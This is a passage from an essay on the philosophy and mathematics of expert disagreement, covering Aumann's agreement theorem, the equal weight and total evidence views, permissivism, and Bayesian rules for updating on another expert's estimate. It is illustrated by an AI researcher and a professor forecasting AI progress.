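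The speakers do not even need to exchange precise estimates. Aaronson imagines an eavesdropper who has the same prior and hears the whole conversation but has no private evidence. Each speaker only needs to say whether their estimate is well above, well below or close to the eavesdropper's. This increases the number of messages by a constant factor, but the number still does not depend on the amount of evidence.

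The bound limits the number of messages but not the computation needed between them. To interpret a reply, the researcher has to work out what the professor would have said in each world she considers possible, which depends on what he thinks she would have said, and so on back through the conversation. Aaronson devised a method that samples possible worlds instead of listing them all. The number of samples does not grow with the amount of evidence, but even for very loose agreement, with *ε* and *δ* both at one half, the calculation needs more than 2^36,864 steps, a number with over 11,000 digits. Aaronson expected that better methods would reduce this and that real reasoners would do better than the worst case. Still, the result shows that a short conversation is enough for two experts to agree, but doesn't give them a practical way to have one.

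Quick agreement also doesn't make the experts right. Aaronson calculates the chance of success from their shared prior, so the guarantee may fail if that prior is badly wrong about the world.

### Predicting the other's next estimate

Most real arguments never reach the point where both sides know that neither will change their mind again. The economist Robin Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved a result that applies in the middle of a conversation. If two rational people share a prior, neither can tell the other, "I expect your future estimate to be higher (or lower) than my current one."

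In the example, the researcher has just said 60% and does not know what the professor saw. She thinks there is a 28% chance that he saw failures and will reply 12/28, or 43%, and a 72% chance that he saw none and will reply 48/72, or 67%. The average of his possible replies is

28/100 × 12/28 + 72/100 × 48/72 = 60%

He will probably end up slightly above her, but he may end up far below, so the average difference is zero. Hanson proves that this is always the case by adding up estimates over the set *M*, as Aumann does. The proof still holds if either person learns something new in the meantime.

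People don't usually disagree in the way the theorems predict. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) gives the example of John and Mary, who see a car speed away. John says it is six years old and Mary says three. A real Mary can be fairly sure that John's next estimate will be more than three, but a rational Mary with the same prior as John should expect it to be three on average. Likewise, if an AI company's researcher says 60% and would bet that her academic critic will answer with a lower number, at least one assumption behind the theorems has failed. The theorems assume that the two share a prior, are honest, trust each other's rationality and know what the other might have observed.

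### Must rational people share a prior?

Economists have argued most about the common prior. Morris (1995) asked why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both from each decision maker. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman quotes what Morris considered perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors: if people had them, they could never publicly disagree about anything, yet apparently rational people do so all the time.

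Aumann's defence was that people's probabilities should differ only where their information differs. On this view, if the professor and the researcher had read the same material and had the same experiences over those months, any remaining difference between their probabilities would mean that at least one of them had made a mistake. But hardly anyone can say which prior is correct for a claim like the one about 2028.

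*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) avoids that difficulty by asking where people's priors came from. Suppose a person thinks that chance could as easily have given her the professor's prior and him hers. Hanson argues that she then has no reason to prefer her own, and that if her prior is consistent with what she believes about its origin, the two priors must be the same. She can rationally keep a different prior only if she disputes the origins, for instance by claiming that hers came from a process that was better at tracking the truth. Cowen and Hanson compare the case to a man who discovers that a memory error has changed a long-held belief. He would want to correct it, and it is hard to see why he should be more tolerant of accidents that happened earlier in life.

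Aaronson draws the opposite conclusion from the same theorems. He finds that the length of the conversation is not a serious obstacle to agreement, so he blames the assumption of a common prior, which he calls "fundamentally misguided". Five-year-olds at Sunday school are not updating a shared prior over all possible religions, and nothing in physics or biology gives us reason to expect one. A person can work out what she would believe with someone else's prior, but she is not obliged to believe it. Aaronson doubts that only one prior is rational, though he does not think they all are, since "rational" would then mean nothing.

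Hanson's question is useful to AI experts even if they side with Aaronson. People who expect rapid progress are probably more likely to join an AI company, and people who distrust the industry's promises to stay outside it. So the researcher and the professor may have disagreed before either had any private evidence. If neither can explain why the way they formed their opinion was more reliable than the other's, they have a reason to move their starting points closer together, though this doesn't prove that the starting points must be identical.

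Lederman found a gap in Morris's argument that affects both sides. Public disagreement refutes common priors only if the people also have common knowledge of what their prior is, which Aumann's proof assumes without stating. We can retell one of Lederman's examples with a die. Evens learns whether the number is in the pair 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, and Odds learns whether it is low (1–3) or high (4–6). Each then gives a probability that the number is even. Evens always says 1/2. If the number is low, Odds says 1/3. If it is high, Odds would have a different prior, on which a 5 is four times as likely as either a 4 or a 6, and would again say 1/3.

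If the number is 1, Evens and Odds both think that the die is fair, and each knows that the other thinks so. But Odds cannot rule out a 3, and if the number were 3, Evens could not rule out a 4, and so could not rule out that Odds has the strange prior. This doubt is enough to let them disagree knowingly, at 1/2 and 1/3, even though they have the same prior and update it correctly. So it is not enough that the researcher and the professor both began at 20%; they also have to know this about each other, and know that they know it.

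### Honesty and rationality

The professor must also believe that the researcher means what she says. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that she is a promoter who would say 60% whatever she had seen, perhaps because she owns shares in her company. Her report then moves him only to 24%, instead of 43%. Because of his own experience of failures, he thought an honest researcher had only an 8% chance of reporting 60%, while a promoter was certain to report it. Hearing 60% therefore raises his estimate of the chance that she is a promoter from 10% to 59%.

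Cowen and Hanson argue that small doubts about honesty or misunderstanding leave room only for small disagreements. This is true if the doubts are still small after both sides have stated their estimates. But the calculation shows that a surprising estimate can turn a small doubt into a large one, and estimates of AI progress often surprise the other side. The professor would then no longer know the researcher's real estimate, so the posteriors would not be common knowledge and Aumann's theorem would not apply.

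The researcher can reduce the professor's suspicion by giving herself a reason not to exaggerate, such as a recorded forecast that will embarrass her if it fails. It is harder to reassure him about her rationality. The developers in METR's 2025 trial sincerely believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, so the professor can fully trust a user's honesty and still doubt her judgement.

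The theorems allow people to have biases, as long as they correct for them. Cowen and Hanson compare a reasonable person to a company whose chief executive knows that the staff are unreliable and corrects their reports. A researcher who knows that she tends to be too easily impressed by new models can likewise treat her excitement as data. The theorems also require that she and the professor each know that the other makes this kind of correction.

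If they still disagree, they may have to admit that they disagree about each other's errors. Hanson's *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) concerns people who want to reason perfectly but lack the computing power. If two such people meet some simple tests of consistency and still knowingly disagree about a fact, they must also disagree about the size of someone's average error. That average is taken over every possible state of the world, so nothing they have seen of the actual state bears on it. On this result, the researcher could not defend an open disagreement just by citing her months of private evidence. She would also have to think that the professor underestimates his own average error or overestimates hers.

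### Decoding an impression

When evidence consists of impressions, the first assumption to fail is usually that each person knows what the other might have observed. Two colleagues who have worked together for years may have similar priors and trust each other's honesty and judgement, but can still have no idea how to interpret each other's numbers.

Aaronson asks how two people can know each other's partitions, and notes that without this knowledge their messages would be useless. The standard answer is to include both people's states of mind in the description of each world. Each person then knows, for every world, what the other would know in it. The professor needs the full list of what the researcher could have seen, and how likely each possibility would be if the claim were true and if it were false, but he doesn't need to know what she actually saw.

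In the 1,000 worlds of the example, the researcher's months with the model either impressed her or did not. Real months could go in many more ways. They might have included a brilliant proof on the third day, a slow accumulation of small surprises, or a week in which nothing worked followed by one in which everything did. She could not list all the alternatives, let alone say what estimate she would have reached in each. The LessWrong review describes the result as a "cognitive dead-end", in which a listener hears that the other person is now at 70% and cannot work out what this implies.

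A secret test result can be easier to decode than an openly described impression. Suppose the company announced beforehand that the researcher would give its model 100 specified tasks and base her estimate on the score. The professor could list the possible scores and judge how likely each would be if the claim were true. When she gave her estimate of 60%, he could work out roughly what the score was, even if the company never published it.

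He could do without the list by working out her likelihood ratio from her prior and taking it on trust, but only if her evidence is independent of his, given the truth. An example in the LessWrong review shows how much overlap matters. A coin has an even chance of being biased towards heads or towards tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Two people each see one flip, and both see heads, so each puts the probability that the coin favours heads at 90%. If they saw the same flip, 90% is still correct after they talk. If they saw different flips, it should be 99%. If there is an even chance that they saw the same one, it should be 94%. Two AI experts who cannot say what formed their impressions also cannot say how much those impressions overlap. How far the professor should shift his estimate when he does not know the researcher's prior needs a separate calculation.

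Impressions raise another difficulty, because the partition model assumes that people know what they know, so the researcher should know exactly which cell she is in. Kahneman and Klein's nurses could not at first have said which cell they were in. Lederman shows that disagreement can survive common knowledge of the estimates if it is not common knowledge that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Disagreement can also survive if people cannot take for granted that everyone updates only on truths. A researcher who remembers a model succeeding more often than it did is updating on a falsehood, and she and the professor may both be unable to tell.

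### The charge of dishonesty

Cowen and Hanson think such excuses explain only a little of the disagreement we see, and tentatively conclude that most of it is dishonest. They call a disagreement dishonest when it arises mainly because people break standards of reasoning that they apply to others, even if nobody lies.

Cowen and Hanson observe that disagreement bothers people very little. People are embarrassed to be caught in a contradiction, and clever people contradict themselves less. But clever people disagree as much as everyone else, without shame, and people who have learned about Aumann's theorem keep disagreeing too. Cowen and Hanson suggest that people have "self-favoring priors", the belief, before seeing any evidence, that they reason better than others. Combined with chance influences on opinion, such as mood and what a person encountered first, this belief could produce endless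 disputes. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten in their field.

With a self-favouring prior, John believes that he reasons better than Mary, but admits that he would have believed the reverse if he had been Mary. Differences between them, such as eyesight or training, could be evidence about who is right, but the fact that one of them is "me" could not. Cowen and Hanson note that people readily complain when a manager trusts his own judgement over that of better-qualified staff, or when a judge hears a case in which she has an interest. They infer that people reject self-favouring beliefs in others while keeping their own, and that self-deception hides this from them.

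The surveys support the claim that people overrate themselves, though the first is weaker evidence than it seems. Aaronson points out that 94% of professors could be better than average if a few colleagues were bad enough, but he doubts that the professors would have answered differently about the median. The inference from everyday complaints is more doubtful. Someone can reject one obvious source of bias, such as a judge's financial interest, without accepting that all rational people share a prior.

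Another reply draws on Lederman's examples of scientists who have debated for decades and jurors who have deliberated sincerely through a long trial. If people can knowingly disagree because they lack common knowledge of their priors or methods, then a lasting disagreement is not in itself a sign of self-flattery. These scientists and jurors assess evidence about as well as humans can, and a standard of rationality that they all failed would be hard to apply to anybody. Cowen and Hanson would answer that even the best human assessments may be biased. Some philosophers also defend standing firm on grounds unrelated to common knowledge.

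Cowen and Hanson's charge is weakest against experts who rely on impressions, because they have an innocent reason for not changing their estimates. A professor who cannot tell what the researcher's 60% implies about her months with the unreleased model is not necessarily flattering himself when he stays near 11%. That difficulty is a reason to be unsure how far to move toward her estimate, but it does not justify ignoring it. If he treats her number as worthless while expecting her to take his seriously, the charge fits him well. He could check by imagining that he had spent those months with the unreleased model and she had spent them with the public ones. If he would then want her to defer to him, he should give her estimate the same weight now.

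## Must experts give ground to someone whose evidence they cannot see?

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen (1996), in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, describes a disagreement that more discussion could not settle. Van Inwagen believes that free will is incompatible with determinism. David Lewis, whom he considered a philosopher of "truly formidable intelligence", understood every argument for this view and still rejected the view. Van Inwagen's best guess is that his belief could still be justified by "some sort of philosophical insight" that Lewis lacked. The insight would have to be incommunicable, because van Inwagen had done everything possible to convey it and Lewis still disagreed.

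Van Inwagen admits that this guess may be wrong, but is confident that there is some good answer, because otherwise nobody could justifiably take a side on a contested question in philosophy or politics, such as whether capital punishment deters crime. This is a weak argument for the insight itself, since it rests mainly on not wanting to become a sceptic.

The researcher in the example could defend her 60% in the same way, by saying she has a feel for AI that the professor lacks. Her case is better in one respect, because she has spent months with a model that the professor has never used. Van Inwagen and Lewis knew the same arguments, so the supposed insight concerned only what those arguments showed.

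Feldman (2007), in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, replies that the other side may have an insight too. In his example, two people with equally good eyesight look out at a university quad. One seems to see the dean in the middle, and the other seems to see nobody. Each has a reasonable belief until they tell each other what they see. Then both should suspend judgment, because one of them is mistaken and neither has any reason to think it is the other. Feldman thinks the same is true of insights. Someone who knows that both sides have one, and trusts only his own, is favouring it merely because it occurred to him.

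Feldman's argument also applies to ordinary evidence that each side holds separately. Suppose one detective has strong evidence against Lefty and another has equally strong evidence against Righty, but only one of the two suspects can be guilty. Once each detective learns that the other has a good case, neither can reasonably keep believing that her own suspect is guilty, unless she has reason to think the other's evidence is worse.

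Feldman considers only belief, disbelief and suspended judgment, but AI experts can suspend judgment without putting the probability at 50%. In the example, someone with both experts' evidence would put it at 43%. As with the detectives, neither the researcher nor the professor should keep an estimate based on half the evidence just because that half is their own.

The researcher may still have reason to give her own half more weight. For instance, she could argue that a newer model is a better guide to 2028 than the public ones. She can tell the professor this without revealing anything she saw, and he can judge whether it is a good reason.

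### When is evidence of evidence evidence?

Feldman's reply relies on the principle that "evidence of evidence is evidence". If the professor learns that the researcher has evidence for rapid progress, he gains some evidence for it too. Tal and Comesaña (2017), in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, give the example of a news report that scientists have found strong evidence linking cancer to frequent phone use. Readers should become more confident of the link, even if they don't know what that evidence is.

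Fitelson (2011), in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, showed that evidence that someone has evidence for a claim is not always evidence for the claim itself. In one example, John is shown a card drawn from a standard pack, and Jim, who has not seen it, learns that it is black. For Jim, the chance that John saw the ace of spades rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, and seeing that card would prove that it is an ace. But the chance that the card is an ace stays the same, at 4 in 52 before and 2 in 26 after, because the news also rules out the two red aces. Jim therefore has evidence that John has one particular proof that the card is an ace, but no new reason to think that it is one.

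Tal and Comesaña point out that Jim's news makes it no more likely that John has *some* proof of an ace. But they accept that a variant by the philosopher William Roche is a counterexample even to the version of the principle about what evidence a person has. The same thing could happen in an AI company. Suppose the professor thinks there is a 30% chance that secret tests at the researcher's company went extremely well, and that one employee in ten has seen the results. He then learns that the researcher is one of them. The chance that she has seen excellent results rises from 3% to 30%, but the chance that such results exist is still 30%, so he has no reason to change his forecast.

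Tal and Comesaña conclude that the principle should be about what evidence exists, whether or not anyone has it. In their revised version, news that there is evidence for a claim supports the claim, unless the news also undermines that evidence. For example, an AI company might report that its model scored 95% on a research test but had been trained on the answers.

Feldman proposed a different repair, which is that if Jim has evidence that John has evidence for a claim, then Jim has *some* evidence for the claim. In *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)*, Comesaña and Tal show that this is true but useless, because almost any information includes some part that supports a given claim, even if the information as a whole does not. For example, when Jim learns that the card is black, he also learns that it is not the jack of hearts, which taken alone raises the chance of an ace from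 4 in 52 to 4 in 51.

Roche then found a counterexample to Tal and Comesaña's principle. Roche, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence? Screening-Off vs. No-Defeaters*, imagines that you are 85% sure that a meeting is at 3:30 when you learn that your colleague John is confident of it. You know how John's opinions generally turn out. In whole numbers, 540 of them divide like this:

| John's opinions | True | False |
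|---|---|---|
| Confident, with strong evidence | 324 | 36 |
| Confident, without strong evidence | 0 | 40 |
| Not confident, without strong evidence | 135 | 5 |

John has strong evidence for 90% of his confident opinions, compared with 67% of all his opinions, so his confidence makes it more likely that he has strong evidence. Strong evidence also makes his opinions more likely to be true, since 90% of those with strong evidence are true, compared with 85% overall. Yet only 324 of his 400 confident opinions are true, because he is always wrong when he is confident without strong evidence. Learning that he is confident should therefore lower your estimate that he is right from 85% to 81%.

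Roche's own repair rules such cases out. Under this repair, John's confidence supports the claim if it does not count against the claim either when we already know that his evidence is strong or when we already know that it is not. The example fails the second condition because, when John lacks strong evidence, 75% of his opinions are true but none of his confident ones are.

Moretti (2016), in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*, argues that Tal and Comesaña's principle is false. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, argues that Moretti's and Roche's objections both fail and offers a different objection to the principle.

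The professor can check Roche's condition in practice. Her 60% should raise his estimate if it makes it more likely that strong evidence exists, unless he thinks unfounded confidence at her company is a bad sign. It could be a bad sign if the company promoted its models hardest when its research had stalled. Without a reason like that, he should treat her estimate as evidence.

### The case for equal weight

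Philosophers call people epistemic peers when they are about equally well informed and competent on a question. On the conciliatory view, someone who disagrees with a peer should move towards the peer's opinion. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) argues for this using the example of a restaurant bill. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, while another gets $45. The two have often done this before, and each was right in about half of their disagreements. Tonight, neither is more tired or more confident, and neither has had more wine. Christensen concludes that both should consider the two answers about equally likely.

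Mental arithmetic is unlike forming an impression of AI, but Christensen also gives an example from weather forecasting, which depends partly on judging similarities. Two forecasters have the same data and training and equally good records, but one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Christensen thinks they too should move their estimates closer together.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion counts for exactly as much as one's own. Suppose two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch a long series of horse races, and one of them is 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she will expect to have been right about 70 times, and will therefore think herself the better judge. She will have reached this conclusion without learning the result of any race, just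 by comparing her opinions with her friend's and assuming that most of the mistakes were his. Elga finds this absurd, even if she is in fact the better judge.

The equal weight view needs a rule for deciding who counts as a peer. Without one, the professor could reason that the true probability is about 11%, that the researcher's 60% is therefore a bad mistake, and that he need not listen to someone who makes such mistakes. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, says that conciliatory views depend partly on ruling this out by requiring people to judge the other side's reliability independently of their own reasoning about the disputed question.

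Elga turns the rule into a calculation. When you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before working through the question, to being right if you disagreed in circumstances like these. For example, if you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, you might have expected to be right in 80% of your disagreements on hot days. When you do disagree on a hot day, you should then be 80% confident that you are right.

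The same calculation deals with an apparent counterexample to the equal weight view. If you think a modest dinner costs $28 each and your friend says $280, you should obviously trust your own answer more. Elga agrees, because you would have expected beforehand that an answer that strikes you as insane is probably wrong. But if your friend finds your answer equally insane, and each of you has sometimes been right in past disputes of this kind, you should give both answers equal weight. Bogardus (2009) also defends equal weight but finds this explanation inadequate, and relies instead on a distinction between knowledge from reports and knowledge from direct acquaintance.

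The rule is harder to apply to an impression than to a calculation. You can set aside a calculation and still remember how good a friend is at arithmetic. But the professor's belief that industry researchers are easily impressed may come from the same months of failures that produced his 11%. If he cannot tell which of his opinions those months shaped, he cannot be sure he has set their influence aside.

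Critics also object that giving peers equal weight would leave people with no convictions on any controversial subject. As Elga notes, someone with 99 peers would have to give her own careful thought only one hundredth of the total weight. This is less troubling for forecasters than for philosophers, because a forecaster who moves from 60% to 40% still has an opinion.

Another problem is that equal weight is itself controversial, as Weatherson observes. If its supporters gave equal weight to peers who reject it, they would have to become less confident in it. Elga accepted a form of this objection in *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010), arguing that conciliatory views can give incoherent advice about disagreement itself. Elga's answer is to be conciliatory about many things but not about how to respond to disagreement. This exception does not change how the view applies to claims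 about AI in 2028, though it may look arbitrary.

### Does it matter who read the evidence correctly?

A more serious objection is that giving both opinions equal weight can make the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two experts study the same published tests, which in fact support a probability of 30%. Both misread them, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%. If they split the difference, they end up at 80%. It would be strange if this were now the rational estimate, when all they have added to the tests is two misreadings.

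Kelly (2010) argues from cases like this for the total evidence view, which holds that what people should believe after a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and the fact that a peer interpreted it differently. The disagreement is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable their reasoning is. Christensen, in an interview with 3:16, called this a "weird, indirect sort of evidence". The published tests count directly for or against the forecast, while a peer's opinion counts mostly by suggesting that one may have misread the tests.

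The total evidence view can treat two peers differently. If the tests support 30% and the experts reach 30% and 70%, the expert at 30% need not move as far as the one at 70%. Kelly had earlier defended a less conciliatory position, which Elga calls the right-reasons view. In its most extreme version, someone who has judged the evidence correctly may ignore a peer's disagreement.

The main problem with Kelly's view is that the expert who misread the tests feels just as sure that she read them correctly. Telling both experts to give weight to the correct reading therefore does not help them find out who has it. A third person can at least check their readings of published tests, but nobody else can check how well the researcher interpreted months of private impressions. Kelly's view might still be the right account of who is rational, because people can follow the evidence properly without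 being able to prove that they have.

### May experts trust their own intuitions more?

Ralph Wedgwood defends a steadfast view, that people may hold their ground to some extent because their intuitions are their own. Elga describes it as a close cousin of the view that one's own opinion deserves extra weight. Wedgwood argues that our own intuitions can affect our beliefs more directly than other people's can. The researcher's sense that a model understands a problem can lead her directly to a belief. The professor's contrary sense can affect her only through her belief that he has it, and she then needs some reason to think his intuitions are reliable. She can't demand such a reason for all her own intuitions, since she would have to rely on some of them to assess it.

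This explains why people must begin by trusting themselves, but it does not show that they should continue to when they have good evidence about someone else. If the researcher learns that the professor has been right as often as she has, she has the reason that Wedgwood asks for. If she still gives her own intuition a 70% chance of being correct, she is like Elga's racegoer, who would come to think herself the better judge without learning any results.

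The steadfast view is more plausible when the other person is almost a stranger. A researcher who reads an anonymous estimate of 11% online has months of experience with her own judgment and none with the author's. But a conciliatory philosopher could agree that she may hold firm, since the researcher has no independent reason to count the author as a peer.

### Can one body of evidence support two estimates?

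Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can rationally support more than one estimate. If it is true, both experts might be right to keep their estimates. Feldman rejects permissivism in favour of the Uniqueness Thesis, which says that a body of evidence justifies only one attitude to a claim. Christensen notes that when evidence is thin, that attitude may be a range of probabilities rather than a precise number.

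Christensen illustrates the problem with permissivism using two doctors who have examined the same patient. One theory of the illness is simpler, and the other fits the data slightly better. The doctor who cares more about simplicity gives the simpler theory a 65% probability, and her colleague, who cares more about fit, gives it 35%. The treatment for the simpler theory is excruciating. Could the first doctor prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supports her colleague's opinion equally well? If she thinks his way of weighing evidence is just as accurate in general, she has no reason to expect hers to be more accurate in this case. If she thinks it is less accurate, it is hard to see why she should call it equally rational.

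Roger White, whom Christensen credits with a similar argument, argues against permissivism, the view that the same evidence can permit both belief and disbelief. If permissivism were true, he says, a pill that produced one or the other at random would give a person an opinion as rational as one reached by weighing the evidence. Miriam Schoenfield defends permissivism by replying that people weigh evidence by their own standards, and that someone who accepts a standard expects it to lead to the truth more often than a random pill would. That person can also accept that someone with other standards is rational, while expecting them to be wrong more often.

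Schoenfield's answer avoids the pill but allows only limited tolerance. The doctor can call her colleague rational, meaning that he reasons well by his own standards, but she must still think his standards are a worse guide to the truth than hers. Feldman would ask what reason she has for preferring hers once she has seen the alternative. He compares choosing standards without such a reason to choosing a path at an unmarked fork in the road. A traveller can sensibly take the left path, but that gives him no reason to believe it is the correct one.

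Feldman's demand may be too strict, because it assumes that people can state their starting points and assess them together. *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality* (2013) objects that different starting points usually lead people to disagree about both what the evidence is and how to weigh it. When a model solves a hard problem and then miscounts a list, the professor may see a revealing failure, while the researcher may see a quirk that the next version will fix.

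Even if permissivism is true, it does not justify AI experts ignoring each other, because it concerns people with the same evidence, and the researcher and the professor have different evidence. Suppose that the public material permits any prior from 10% to 30%, that he starts at 10% and she at 30%, and that their private evidence is as strong as before. If each uses only their own private evidence, he reaches 5% and she reaches 72%. If each also fully accounts for the other's evidence, he reaches 25% and she reaches 56%. Permissivism could justify the remaining gap of 31 percentage points, but not the original gap of 67.

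Even if permissivism is true, experts can also make ordinary mistakes. A doctor who values simplicity may still misapply her own standard, and a colleague's surprise can be a sign that she has. Christensen told 3:16 that he once thought uniqueness and conciliation were closely related but now sees them as largely separate issues.

### Three disputes about a model

The positions give different advice in some AI disputes and nearly the same advice in others. In the table, "steadfast" refers to Wedgwood's view.

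| | Both have tacit evidence | Only one has seen the model | Each doubts the other because of the disputed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Treat the two impressions alike, if both people seem equally reliable | The other should defer about the model | Set those doubts aside and judge competence by other means |
| Total evidence | Move less if you read your own evidence correctly | The other should defer about the model | The doubts may be justified for whoever read the evidence correctly |
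| Steadfast | Move, but favour your own impression | The other should defer about the model | Some distrust is permissible, unless the other has a good record |

Suppose first that two experts have used the same model for six months and can't explain why one finds it more capable than the other does. On all three positions, both should revise their views, because each has learned that someone else formed a different impression. The positions differ on how much they should revise. A total evidence theorist would say that it depends on who interpreted their experience correctly, but the two experts have no way to tell. If they are equally experienced and neither has a better record, they have little practical choice but to treat their impressions alike. This need not mean averaging their probabilities, because Elga's view concerns how likely each person is to be right and does not generally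 require an average.

The positions agree most when only the researcher has seen the model. The professor then has no intuition about it to trust and has not misread any evidence. Christensen regards such cases as easy, and holds that if a friend has more evidence, one should move towards her opinion.

The professor still has some evidence of his own about AI in general, and Elga explains how he can defer without discarding it. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, a person who has secretly seeded the clouds should adopt the chance she would give if she knew about the seeding. Likewise, the professor should ask what the researcher would think if she had also seen his failures, which again gives 43%. This assumes that he trusts her judgment completely, including her starting point, which Elga thinks is rarely reasonable. Having seen the model helps her judge what it does today, but helps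 her less in predicting what research will achieve by 2028.

The researcher has less reason to move towards the professor's view if she has used the public models as much as he has. But she should not dismiss his view just because he hasn't seen the new model. He may have seen the public models fail on problems she never tried, and the new model may fail on them too.

The positions differ most when each side's low opinion of the other comes from the dispute itself. The researcher thinks that anyone at 11% has failed to understand what is happening, and the professor thinks that anyone at 60% has fallen for hype. Feldman answers that claims about competence need evidence like any others. If either side has such evidence, it can present it, and if neither does, neither has a basis for preferring its own judgment. Under the independence rule, both experts must likewise look for reasons that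 do not depend on the forecast, such as past accuracy, relevant experience or a financial interest. An estimate can still be absurd enough to discredit the person who gives it, as with the $280 dinner, but neither 11% nor 60% is that absurd, because informed people hold views close to both.

Elga allows more distrust when a disagreement is part of a larger one. If two people also disagree about most related questions, each has reason to think the other a poor judge of the whole subject. Setting those questions aside may leave them too little basis for considering each other peers. The researcher and the professor could easily be in this position if they also disagree about whether benchmarks measure real ability, whether models reason and whether companies exaggerate. Elga's reply then allows each to give the other's opinion little weight. It would also allow two isolated camps to dismiss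 each other indefinitely, each citing the other's many supposed errors as proof of incompetence. The researcher and the professor have a better chance of escaping this than people who disagree about free will, because they will learn the answers to some of their related questions, such as which tasks the next model can do, long before the end of 2028.

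## How far should one expert move on hearing another's estimate?

Elga advised the professor to ask what the researcher would think if she had also seen his failures, and this raised his estimate from 11% to 43%. He got a definite answer only because he knew that she had started from 20% and that her evidence was separate from his. Real experts seldom know either fact about each other, and a wrong guess can change the answer by 15 percentage points or more.

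### An estimate as data

When a thermometer reads 39 degrees, a doctor asks how probable that reading would be with a fever and without one. An expert can treat another expert's estimate the same way. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) presented the first theory of consulting experts wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985) then studied how a person with her own probability should update on the probabilities of several experts. If she consults only one expert, she multiplies her own odds by the likelihood ratio of that expert's report.

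The professor doesn't need to know what the researcher might have seen to work out this ratio. Many different kinds of months could have taken her from 20% to 60%, but each must have had a likelihood ratio of 6, because only a factor of 6 turns odds of 1/4 into 3/2. If every one of those histories is six times as probable when the claim is true, then so is the event that one or another of them happened. Her report of 60% therefore has a likelihood ratio of 6 as well. This gives a simple rule:

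new odds = own odds × (other's odds ÷ other's prior odds)

The professor moved from 11% to 43% this way, and the same calculation brings the researcher to 43% too, since 3/2 × (1/8 ÷ 1/4) = 3/4 in odds. Genest and Schervish derived a product formula of this kind for experts whose opinions are independent given the truth.

In the earlier example of the 1,000 worlds, she is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the things she calls 60% likely happen 60% of the time. The professor still shouldn't simply adopt her 60%, because he knows that he saw failures, and in the worlds where he did and she says 60%, the claim is true only 43% of the time. Her calibration over all the worlds does not carry over to the ones he still considers possible. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* therefore suggests that calibration cannot usefully be defined without reference to the person who will use the estimate.

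### Multiplying the odds directly

Full Bayesian updating requires an opinion about every number the other person might report. With two yes-or-no questions and two peers who answer in tenths, this already means keeping track of more than 300,000 possibilities, according to Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. They propose a shortcut called Upco, which multiplies the two people's odds:

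new odds = own odds × other's odds

In the example, upco gives odds of 1/8 × 3/2 = 3/16, a probability of 16%, when the correct answer is 43%. The two rules agree only if the other person's prior was 50% (odds of 1). Upco matches Bayes' rule for a listener who thinks the chance of hearing a given number is proportional to that number if the claim is true, and to 100% minus that number if it is false. If reports come in multiples of 10%, this listener gives "60%" a probability of 6/55 if the claim is true and 4/55 if it is false, a ratio of only 1.5.

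Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, show that multiplying two people's final odds also multiplies their priors, which gives the wrong answer when the prior is not even. The professor would in effect start from 1/4 × 1/4, or 6%, because he would count the public material that made them both doubtful once in his own odds and again in hers.

This mistake can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose two researchers both start at 20%, gather separate evidence, and both rise to 30%. Their combined evidence should raise the estimate to 42%, but Upco would lower it to 16%.

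Easwaran and colleagues recognize that an even prior is often wrong, and they offer a correction. It uses the "break-even point", their term for the report that would leave the listener's estimate unchanged. The basic rule sets this point at 50%, but friends planning a Saturday at the beach in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time, should set it at 80%. A listener can make the correction by adding an imaginary peer whose estimate is as far from 50% as the break-even point, but on the other side. For the professor, the break-even point is 20%, so the imaginary peer says 80%, which is odds of 4. Multiplying 3/16 by 4 gives 3/4, which is again the correct answer.

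With this repair, multiplying has a clear advantage over averaging. Easwaran and colleagues take a case from Christensen in which a doctor is 97% confident of a dosage and an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% confident. Averaging would make the first doctor less confident, even though her colleague's estimate supports hers. Upco raises her confidence to just over 99.8%. The effect is greater for claims that seemed unlikely at first. If two AI researchers had independently risen from 20% to 60%, each should move to 90% on hearing the other's estimate.

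### When the starting point is hidden

The researcher's "60%" could be a sign of strong evidence or of none at all, depending on where she started. The professor, at 11%, should respond to the same number in very different ways:

| Researcher's prior | Likelihood ratio implied by her 60% | Professor's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5 | 63% |
| 20% | 6 | 43% |
| 40% | 2.25 | 22% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 16% |
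| 60% | 1 | 11% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 6% |

In the last row, her months with the model disappointed her, so he should become more sceptical on hearing her estimate, even though it is five times his own.

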